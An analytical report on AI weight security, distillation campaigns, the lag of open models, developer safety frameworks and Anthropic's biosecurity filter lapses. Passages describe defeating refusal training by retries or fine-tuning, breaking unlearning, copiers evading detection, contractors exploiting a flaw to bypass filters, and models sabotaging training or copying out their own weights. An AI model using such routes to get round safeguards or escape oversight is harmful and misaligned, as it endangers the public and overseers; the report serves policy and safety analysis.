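Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is a better test. The NSA, CISA and the FBI say that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, then one of Anthropic's newest models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that when K3's weights came out, its general score only matched what the best closed model had reached 95 days earlier. Fable 5 was not yet on sale at that point. If the agencies are right, Moonshot copied from Fable 5 very quickly and still didn't catch up with it.

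K3 was further behind on hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 and found it significantly below the newest closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that distillation may explain the gap. This is plausible because closed models refuse many requests to write working attacks, which would leave a copier with few examples to train on. Deployment controls may therefore protect dangerous abilities from copying better than they protect general coding or reasoning skill.

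### Why guarding the file does not stop copying

These campaigns would have worked equally well against a developer at SL5, the highest level on RAND's scale, because the developer sells the model's answers and has to send them to customers. If each of the 16 million answers was 1,000 tokens long, or about four kilobytes of text, they would total 64 gigabytes. Under an output limit of one gigabyte an hour, all the answers could be sent in under three days, while a thief would need nearly twelve weeks to move two terabytes of weights.

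Outsiders cannot distill a model they have no access to, so weight security does much more to keep an ability exclusive before the model goes on sale than afterwards.

Once a model is on sale, the developer has to detect copying from account activity. Limits on individual accounts don't help much, because sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. Patterns across accounts are more revealing. Anthropic looks for variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their requests.

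The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately reach maximum use. They also advise sharing information with competitors and cloud providers, because a copier who spreads requests over several services may look ordinary to each one. Anthropic has tightened identity checks on the types of account that copiers exploited most often, such as those for students, security researchers and start-ups.

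The agencies' most unusual recommendation is that a company subtly alter its model's answers when it suspects copying, so that they make worse training data. But a customer wrongly suspected of copying would also get worse answers without knowing it. The agencies also say that some copiers already check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures.

So far these measures have slowed copying without stopping it. According to Anthropic, one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each account that the company banned. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that a US House committee found that Chinese companies kept their access through resellers and foreign intermediaries even after American developers tightened their controls. Just Security concludes that technical defences will not deter Chinese developers while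 the incentive to copy stays the same, and calls for government action. The MiniMax case partly supports this view, because MiniMax still got 13 million exchanges even though Anthropic detected the campaign early enough to watch it develop.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Researchers usually measure the lag by taking an open model's score on a test and finding when a closed model first reached it. Raschka and Epoch AI do this with broad indices that combine many tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks a model can complete, and CAISI (2026) measures the general ability of one leading Chinese model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking, as does Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI.

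| Source | Date (2026) | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 3 months |
| Raschka | December | General | Ergo (Amazon) | 6 months |
| Mozilla | September | Length of tasks | Leading open models | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | May | General | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| CAISI | May | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
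| Barry | October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (Z.AI) | 6–7 months |
| UK AISI | July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 (Z.AI) and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |

The newest lags are therefore about three months for general ability and six to seven months for hacking. Part of the spread in the table comes from timing, because a model falls further behind every day until somebody publishes a better one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December.

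The measured lag also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post analyzing 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the broad indices may overstate open models' capabilities. In practice, the lag is probably somewhat longer than the three months Raschka finds.

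Open models may also trail closed models by more on long attacks than on short tasks. UK AISI tested each model on 70 short hacking problems and on a simulated company network, where a full attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short problems, GLM-5.2 did as well as closed models released four months earlier, but on the network it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

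It isn't clear that the lag is shrinking. UK AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed from the six to ten months seen through most of 2025. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows the average lag on its general index growing from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

The largest open models also need a rack of expensive chips, so not everyone can run them as soon as they are published. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year. Groups that can afford to rent computing power therefore get an ability some months before people with a gaming computer.

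### Why safeguards on open models come off

Once a model's weights are published or stolen, the only safeguard left is refusal training, which is easy to defeat. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused one of UK AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

Someone who wants a model that never refuses can retrain it. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, one of the six companies the American agencies named, acknowledge that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training. The attacker doesn't have to collect these examples, because the model will write them when prompted. Even retraining for a harmless purpose can accidentally weaken the safeguards.

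Some developers try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, a technique called unlearning. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have broken leading unlearning methods by retraining the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. So little training could hardly have retaught the subject, so the model probably still had the knowledge.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is more durable, because a user cannot reactivate something the model never learned. In the studies that Tse and colleagues cite, models trained this way resisted harmful retraining far better and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But a user can still supply the missing information, such as by connecting the model to a search engine. The method also seems better suited to biology than to hacking, since a model that is good at programming already has much of what a hacker needs.

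A developer therefore has to judge an open model by what a skilled person could turn it into. OpenAI did this by training its open model for misuse before publishing it. A developer can't undo a mistake at this stage. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and the old copies keep working.

### How much time weight security buys

If open models match a closed model after four months, preventing its theft keeps its abilities from the public for about four months at most. In the invented example of novices and a biological attack, better security removed 0.006 percentage points of risk for each year that a leaked model would have been useful. If an equally capable open model appears after four months, better security removes only 0.002 points. The reduction from the customer filter falls in the same proportion, from 0.06 to 0.02 points, so the filter still removes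 ten times as much risk as better security.

A thief's head start can be longer than the measured lag between closed and open models. Raschka counts from the day a closed model went on sale, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a thief took a model two months before its release, and an open model caught up four months after it, the thief would have had the ability six months before everyone else. The head start could also be longer for abilities that open developers choose to leave out, such as detailed knowledge of pathogens.

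The calculation works only for harms that need a fixed level of ability. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes these from cases that depend on being at the frontier. A novice who needs help to make a known pathogen can use any model above a certain level. A government that wants to lead in AI gets much less from an open model that matches last summer's best, because its rivals already have better models. Preventing theft may be worth more in the second case, even if open models are only a few months behind.

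### The adaptation buffer

Toner's 2025 essay uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the delay before an ability spreads. During this limited period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare for it. UK AISI similarly describes the lag between closed and open models as time for network defenders to prepare.

Toner was arguing against a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands indefinitely. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reproducing any given level of ability falls fast. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. To keep a fixed ability from spreading, a government would have to police smaller and smaller computers. Toner compares this to needing less uranium for a bomb every year, until the traces in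 anyone's garden would be enough.

Weight security is still useful, and Toner supports limited efforts to slow the spread. The buffer ends when the ability becomes widely available, so delaying open release lengthens it. The buffer can also begin earlier if developers forecast an ability, for example by running trials of how much their models help novices with biology. Weight security mainly helps by keeping the buffer from ending early, since a thief who published a stolen model would end it at once.

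The time helps only if people use it to prepare. To defend against hacking, Toner suggests warning the operators of power grids and other critical services, helping them rework their security, and building the newest models' capabilities into defensive software before attackers have equivalent tools. Toner's suggestions for biological threats include screening orders for dangerous materials, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, and developing medicines that work against many pathogens. Toner, who is not a specialist in either field, offers these as rough illustrations of the scale of effort needed.

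Controls on distillation might lengthen the buffer too, but nobody knows by how much. Amazon, which is not among the six companies the agencies named, published Ergo 175 days behind the frontier, while Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind. Copying could account for some of the difference, but the companies differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether it did.

### Where defences take years

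A buffer of a few months is enough for some defences and hopeless for others. If work on a defence begins when the buffer does, the time during which attackers have the ability and the defence isn't ready is:

> Months of exposure = months the defence takes − months of buffer (or zero, if the buffer is longer)

If the buffer is six months, a software company that can fix its product in one month has no exposure, but a hospital group that needs three years to replace its vulnerable equipment is exposed for 30 months.

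Now suppose a thief publishes the model after one month. The software company still has no exposure, but the hospitals are now exposed for 35 months. The argument that defences take years is therefore a good reason not to rely on the buffer, but it doesn't justify giving up on delay, because each month of delay spares the hospitals a month of exposure.

Even a quick fix may come too late to protect users. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix some time before users receive the update, and anyone who studies the change can work out what was wrong. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Z.AI had given vetted security partners access to the model before publishing its weights, so some defenders had a head start. The weakness in this case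 was the delay between writing a fix and delivering it, which a company can shorten only by changing how it ships software.

The amount of repair work is a further difficulty. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of serious software flaws that came to light in October 2026. Lambert's best guess is that more people and money are going into repairs, but that the number of known flaws is rising exponentially and will take a long time to level off.

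Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, is more hopeful. He argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that open models help defenders build systems that can stop one attack and then millions more. Henry Papadatos, an AI risk researcher, replies in the same article that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right about different defenders, since a cloud provider can copy a good defence across all its machines, while a small hospital has to find the money and staff to install it.

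Toner concedes that the buffer may prove too short, that the defences may be too hard to build, or that several new threats may arrive together. Somebody may also find a way to make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Toner doesn't extend the argument to models that escape human control, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

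When defences against a harm are slow, the most direct way to gain time is for open developers to hold back the dangerous ability, and Papadatos thinks they should. Tse and colleagues recommend suspending a release if the model crosses certain red lines. But holding back gains little time if a competitor publishes a similar model a month later.

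## What developers' frameworks and laws prescribe for each risk

The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds (levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards) and outline those safeguards. Google's is the most useful for comparing risks, because it assigns a security level from RAND's scale to each of its main thresholds and explains why. Anthropic and OpenAI divide up the risks differently. All three companies allow themselves to apply less security than they recommend.

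### Google's level for each risk

Google published the current version, 3.1, in April 2026.

| Risk | What the model can do | Level | Google's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | SL2+ | Some defences are hard to build, but the people who would gain most are unlikely to be capable thieves |
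| Cyberattacks | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | SL2+ | States may want the model, but defenders can adapt and automate |
| Manipulation | Systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | SL2+ | The harm builds slowly, and social defences can work |
| Accelerated AI research | Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | SL3 | A thief could move on to stronger models, but the speed-up depends on more than the model alone |
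| Fully automated AI research | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | SL4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon have far stronger AI, perhaps with no defence against it |

Google's SL2+, a level that isn't on RAND's scale, adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to those in RAND's SL2. SL2 itself should stop opportunistic attempts by skilled professionals. Google's examples of added measures include background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team, checks of training data for tampering, and a round-the-clock response to intruders.

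RAND designed SL3 for much the same attackers as SL2+, so the gap between the two is smaller than it sounds. Google's SL3 may add measures that prevent any one person from accessing the weights alone. An engineer trying to copy a model would have to get past background checks and monitoring at SL2+, and would probably also need a colleague's approval at SL3. Google adopts the aims of RAND's levels but not the detailed lists of measures, so its SL3 could differ considerably from another company's.

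The order of the security levels makes sense, because the most likely thieves would want an automated researcher more than help with a biological weapon. But Google's reason for stopping at SL2+ on biological weapons doesn't account for a state stealing the weights and then leaking them. Google agrees that such a leak could be highly damaging but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

SL2+ doesn't aim to stop states, so for cyberattacks the recommendation relies on defenders adapting quickly enough. Google also weighs security against slower innovation, and concludes that only fully automated research clearly justifies a substantial slowdown. It calls its manipulation threshold exploratory.

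Google sets no RAND security level for models that might escape human control. For models that reach a lower threshold, having enough stealth and awareness of their situation to undermine that control, Google only has to judge its security adequate. The main safeguards it describes are regular risk assessments and, where needed, monitoring of the model's written reasoning during high-risk internal work. Google adds that weight security can stop a model from copying itself out, though RAND didn't design its scale for that purpose.

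### How Google's levels have changed

The first version of Google's framework, in May 2024, described several levels of security but did not assign one to each risk. Version 2.0, in February 2025, assigned SL2 to biological weapons and cyberattacks, SL3 to models that speed up AI research and SL4 to models that automate it. Version 3.0, in September 2025, added manipulation at SL2.

Version 3.1 raised the security levels for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation to SL2+ and left the two levels for AI research unchanged. So Google has ranked AI research above every kind of misuse since it first assigned levels.

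### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the whole industry should do from what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. Version 3.4, in force since July, has four thresholds.

| Ability | What the industry should do about theft | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Take precautions against opportunistic theft | Maintain or improve its existing protections |
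| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons | Reach roughly SL4 | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection |
| Acting as a misaligned model with access to sensitive systems | No demand | Report on the model's abilities and tendencies, and on how Anthropic monitors it |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up the work of top research teams | Reach roughly SL4 | Fund ambitious security research, and log and review all critical AI development |

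A precaution against opportunistic theft might be central control over the outside software that staff can install. The security required against the risk of new weapons is much higher because the attacker is different. Anthropic has in mind a team that has millions of dollars and includes recent PhDs from leading universities. Such a team could use the model in place of a specialist whose expertise is shared by perhaps a few hundred people.

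Anthropic makes SL4 depend on which attackers are outside any credible safety regime, and says a developer should protect its weights against the strongest plausible ones. If the United States and China both joined such a regime, for example, their developers would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. The regime could therefore replace some of the security, if each country could check the other's compliance.

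Anthropic does not require protection against theft at the threshold for misaligned models because it is mainly worried about sabotage from inside. A model that helps train its successor could tamper with the training, or with the evidence that staff use to judge whether the successor is safe. Anthropic wants developers to limit what such models can access, review their code and test whether they tend to deceive. In May 2025, it gave a similar reason for excluding sophisticated insiders from its security standard at an earlier AI-research threshold. It said the danger there generally came from AI systems sabotaging the company, not from stolen weights. Neither argument addresses the risk that a model sends its own weights elsewhere, which weight security could prevent.

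Google and Anthropic agree that a model able to automate AI research needs about SL4 security, and that a model that helps novices make known weapons needs less. Their main disagreement about weapons is over models that could replace a leading weapons scientist. Google doesn't recommend higher security for these models, because its only weapons threshold with a recommended level is based on attackers with low to medium resources.

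Google and Anthropic also recommend different security levels for when AI speeds up AI research without fully automating it. If AI helped double the pace of progress while human researchers still did part of the work, Google would probably recommend SL3. Anthropic would recommend about SL4 if AI plausibly caused much of the doubling and the trend seemed likely to bring still faster progress, because that would cross its research threshold. Google argues for the lower level because a thief who takes only the model doesn't get the tools and working practices that produced the speed-up. That seems right for the first few months after a theft, but a capable state could rebuild much of this, perhaps with the stolen model's help.

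Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks or manipulation, so its policy recommends no level of weight security for either. Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with employees who might misuse a model for weapons, hacking or manipulation. For automated research, however, Anthropic wants controls that would hold even against its chief executive.

### OpenAI's framework and its first Critical model

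OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. OpenAI deals with persuasion separately, through its product rules and investigations of misuse.

| Risk | What OpenAI requires at the High threshold |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before outside release |
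| Cyberattacks | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls |

OpenAI asks for security controls that meet its own "High standard", whereas Google specifies a RAND level. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Security controls are the only safeguard OpenAI lists at that threshold, partly because it wants to have invested heavily in security before a model can improve itself without human help.

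The 2025 framework contains no security standard for the Critical threshold. OpenAI promised to halt further development of any model that reached the threshold until the company had specified a standard.

The promise became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, which included stronger protection and encryption of the weights. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also said it would revise the framework.

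On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold, and two days later OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release. The company had delayed some work and strengthened its safeguards but never stopped development completely. Whether it kept its promise depends on whether the new requirements amount to a Critical standard. On 28 September the company was still working on a framework to codify safeguards during training, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

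OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names two ways a model like Astra could cause severe cyber harm: malicious users could exploit it, or it could take unauthorised actions. The paper doesn't list theft, though OpenAI's framework handles security controls separately. The omission suggests that OpenAI saw misuse and misalignment as the main obstacles to releasing Astra.

### When a company may apply less security

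Google can accept a model's security if the model has the recommended level of protection, if Google judges a lower level adequate, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. It may judge a lower level adequate because, for instance, that level matches what other developers apply to similar models.

OpenAI sets stricter conditions for relaxing its safeguards. It must rigorously confirm that another developer has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

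Anthropic treats its SL4 recommendations as goals for the industry, so it can fall short of them without a waiver. If it justifies going ahead partly by citing the risks from competitors, it must publish its comparison with them and explain the benefits of continuing. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to existing risk.

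To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, Google compares misuse risks with a world without generative AI, and OpenAI compares biological uplift with the tools available in 2021. When deciding how much protection the model needs, both also allow a comparison with rivals' current models. This combination is reasonable because the comparison with the older baseline still shows the total risk.

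The waivers make most sense when the comparable model has open weights, because stealing an equally capable closed model then gains a thief little. The case for a waiver is weaker when the comparable model is closed but poorly secured, because outsiders don't have its weights unless someone steals them. If a state has a 50% chance of stealing a rival's model, the first company's security still matters in the half of cases where that theft fails. Google's wording allows it to match weak security in both cases.

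Matching also requires a company to know how well its rivals protect their weights, which is hard to judge from outside. OpenAI's requirement to publish evidence for its comparison would help with this. Under Google's rule, several companies could match each other at a low level of security, and none would have a reason to strengthen its protection first.

### Does one company's security matter if others do nothing?

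Google warns that its security levels do little for society unless the whole industry adopts them. This warning applies to all its thresholds, and Google repeats it for SL4.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first policy committed it to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 Anthropic stopped making promises of this kind that would bind it regardless of what other developers did. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

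The earlier example, in which a state has an independent 20% chance of stealing each of five equally capable models, makes the argument about theft more precise. If one company improves its security, the benefit is:

> Fall in the state's chance of getting a model = fall in that company's risk × chance that the state gets none of the others

The first of the five companies to cut its risk from 20% to 5% reduces the state's chance of success by 15 points × 0.8⁴, or about 6 points. The last company to do so reduces it by 15 points × 0.95⁴, or about 12 points, so the same improvement benefits society about twice as much when the other four have already made it.

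Suppose the improvement is worthwhile only if it removes at least 8 points. The first company would remove 6 and the second 7, so neither has enough reason to start. But if all five improved, they would remove about 45 points together, or 9 each, which is enough to justify improving. Each company could correctly say that acting alone isn't worthwhile, and all five would stay at 20%.

This is a good argument for rules that bind everyone, but a company can also use it as an excuse to wait. By waiting, it keeps the benefit of improving low for its competitors too. If two companies went ahead, the third company to improve would remove almost 9 points, and from then on each improvement would be worth its cost. The first two could also share their methods, which would make it cheaper for the rest to follow.

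The argument hardly applies to a company with a clear lead. If nobody else has an equally capable model, the state can't get one elsewhere, and better security removes the full 15 points. An unreleased model that automates research could easily be in this position. Google's appeal to the whole field is therefore weakest at the threshold where Google recommends the most security.

Anthropic makes a stronger promise for this case. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model capable of automating research, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The condition will be hard to meet, because a company can rarely be sure what its rivals are keeping private. Anthropic also promises to match its competitors if all of them can make strong safety arguments, which would help maintain a high standard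 but wouldn't create one.

Anthropic's reasoning applies better to a pause than to weight security. A company that pauses gives its competitors time to overtake it. Better security can slow research too, but it also protects the company's lead from theft, so the company has a commercial reason to pay for some of it even if its competitors don't.

### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to protecting their most capable models from theft and unauthorised access until they publish or securely delete the weights. Each developer sets its own security goal, which must include protection against insiders and outside attackers who don't work for states. Google's SL2+ adds protection against almost the same groups to SL2, possibly because of the Code.

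The Code exempts a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The exemption follows the same logic as Google's waiver but is narrower, because a rival's poorly guarded closed model doesn't count. Open models have recently been three to eight months behind closed ones on general ability, so the commitment could stop applying to a new closed model within a year. Because open models lag further on hacking, a developer that judged only general ability could stop protecting a model that was still better at hacking than open models.

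California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer with modest protections can comply if it describes them accurately.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* responds to both the Code and the California law. It lists encryption, approval by several people, limits on how fast anyone can access the weights, staff screening, and restricted outgoing connections. OpenAI gives no RAND level, and insiders are the only attackers it specifies that these measures should stop. It describes one set of security measures for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, whereas Google distinguishes between risks. Anthropic also addresses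 legal requirements in separate documents, so the commitments in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* aren't necessarily the ones a regulator would enforce.

The US government has intervened more directly, but to restrict access to models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Withdrawing a model stops customers from misusing or distilling it, but doesn't make its weights harder to steal.

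## Biological and chemical weapons: Anthropic's safeguards since May 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models had. The company could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic science education make a biological or chemical weapon, though it hadn't established that the model would. Some of the protections filtered conversations, and others secured the model's weights. Since then, only the filters are publicly known to have failed.

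### What Anthropic wanted to stop

The filters are language models that check requests and answers in real time and block information that would help someone make a weapon. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), staff wrote rules to separate prohibited uses from harmless ones and from legitimate uses that touch on dangerous subjects. They then generated example conversations of each kind to train the filters. At first the filters covered only biological weapons.

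Anthropic's filters mainly target universal jailbreaks, not single facts that anyone can look up. The biosecurity experts it consulted thought that making such a weapon was a long project with many chances to fail, so a novice would need help repeatedly. A trick that works once, or that makes the model's answers much worse, is of little use over months of work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that February, estimated that a novice would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. It conceded that someone might instead get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone.

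Weight security was meant to keep attackers from getting the same long-term help from a private copy. Anthropic added more than 100 controls. A second employee now had to approve any access to the weights, and the permission expired automatically. Only approved software could run on staff computers.

Anthropic described its limits on outgoing data as the most experimental of the main measures. Like the output limits at RAND's SL4, they rely on the large size of the weights. They were preliminary in 2025, and Anthropic expected to tighten them until a thief would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights before anyone noticed.

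Anthropic designed these controls against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees without access to the systems that process the weights. It did not aim to stop states that specifically targeted the company, or roughly ten other groups of similar ability. In 2025 it reasoned that the model would probably add little to the harm these attackers could already do. But a state that gains nothing from a model can still pass it to people who would. By February 2026, Anthropic's stated reason was more practical, that stopping such attackers would take more investment than it had yet made.

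### Eleven months without filters

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological filters had not run on the platforms where contractors test its models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when the filters came into use, until April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access during that time and had around 133 million exchanges with the models. Most could hold open-ended conversations.

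The cause was a software setting meant for internal use. It turned off the blocking and stopped the system from recording anything the filters would have flagged, so nobody at Anthropic received a warning. Outside companies had vetted the contractors, and many of those companies couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers. Anthropic thinks someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of those companies.

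The contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, far more than the dozens that Anthropic thinks a weapons project would take. To check whether anyone had used the access for such a project, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 review everything people wrote on the platforms during the gap. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have served either good or bad purposes.

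This is fairly good evidence that nobody ran a long weapons project through the platforms, because weeks of requests would have given Sonnet 5 many chances to flag it. It is weaker evidence against a few well-disguised questions. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, describes the review as covering retained transcripts, so the review would have missed any that Anthropic hadn't kept. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also said that finding this gap made it more likely that others existed.

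Access controls on the same platforms also failed in a separate incident. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models that weren't part of their work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights or customer data.

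In February, while the filters were still off for contractors, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It argued that effective public jailbreaks would rarely be available, and that periods with the filters down, which it considered worse, would also be rare. It now says the risk in February was low rather than very low.

Neither failure involved stolen weights, so even perfect weight security would not have prevented them. Routinely testing every way to reach the model might have caught the missing filters much sooner. Anthropic already sent identical prompts to its own service and to the Amazon and Google clouds to check that each blocked the same content, but it hadn't treated the contractor platforms as a source of risk.

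People have tried to misuse Claude itself, rather than a stolen copy, for biology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. WDBO (2026), a Florida radio station, reports that unnamed actors tried to use the company's models for research that could have led to biological weapons, including a request for help making a virus more harmful.

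### How much models help novices

How much such failures matter depends on how much a model can help a novice. Models help a great deal with problems that can be solved on a computer, but the evidence that they help with laboratory work is much weaker.

In Anthropic's own trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders at the consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans. People with only the internet scored 25%, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had set its threshold for concern at 2.8 times the internet-only score, or 70%. Since the margin of error was 13 points, the true effect could have been on either side of the threshold. Every participant still made errors serious enough to cause the plan to fail.

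Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed, though the comparison somewhat favors the novices because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that the novices were not using them as well as they could.

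Making a weapon also takes practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they attempted five tasks that together resemble the laboratory work of producing a virus. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The models ran without safety filters, so the results come close to what someone who stole the model weights could achieve.

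Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. A larger share of people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but chance could plausibly explain the difference. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely.

| Study | What participants did | Success with AI relative to success without | 95% range |
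|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4) | Planned how to acquire a weapon | 2.53 | Not given |
| Zhang and colleagues | Solved biology problems on a computer | 4.16 | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Hong and colleagues | Completed the core laboratory tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Hong and colleagues | Completed a typical laboratory task (estimate) | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The laboratory trial can't rule out a worthwhile benefit from AI. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, about ten people with AI would have finished instead of five, and a trial of this size could easily miss that difference. People with AI also got further on average, with more of them reaching 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. But the models often gave wrong answers about which materials to order, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

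Both studies used models from 2025, so they are a weak guide to what today's models can do. Anthropic said in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) that its newer Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor abilities available nowhere else. If that is right, Fable 5's filters matter more than Opus 4's did. But Anthropic based these claims on its own capability tests, and the laboratory trial is a reason to doubt that high scores translate fully into practical success.

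In Zhang and colleagues' study, nearly 90% of the novices with access to AI models reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Most never used Opus 4, which came out partway through the study, so this is a weak test of Anthropic's filters. But it suggests that in 2025 a novice whom Claude refused could often have got help from another company's model.

### OpenAI's attempt to make an open model dangerous

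A novice can also download a model. In August 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone could make it. Its researchers trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. The modified model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI considered below its High threshold for biology.

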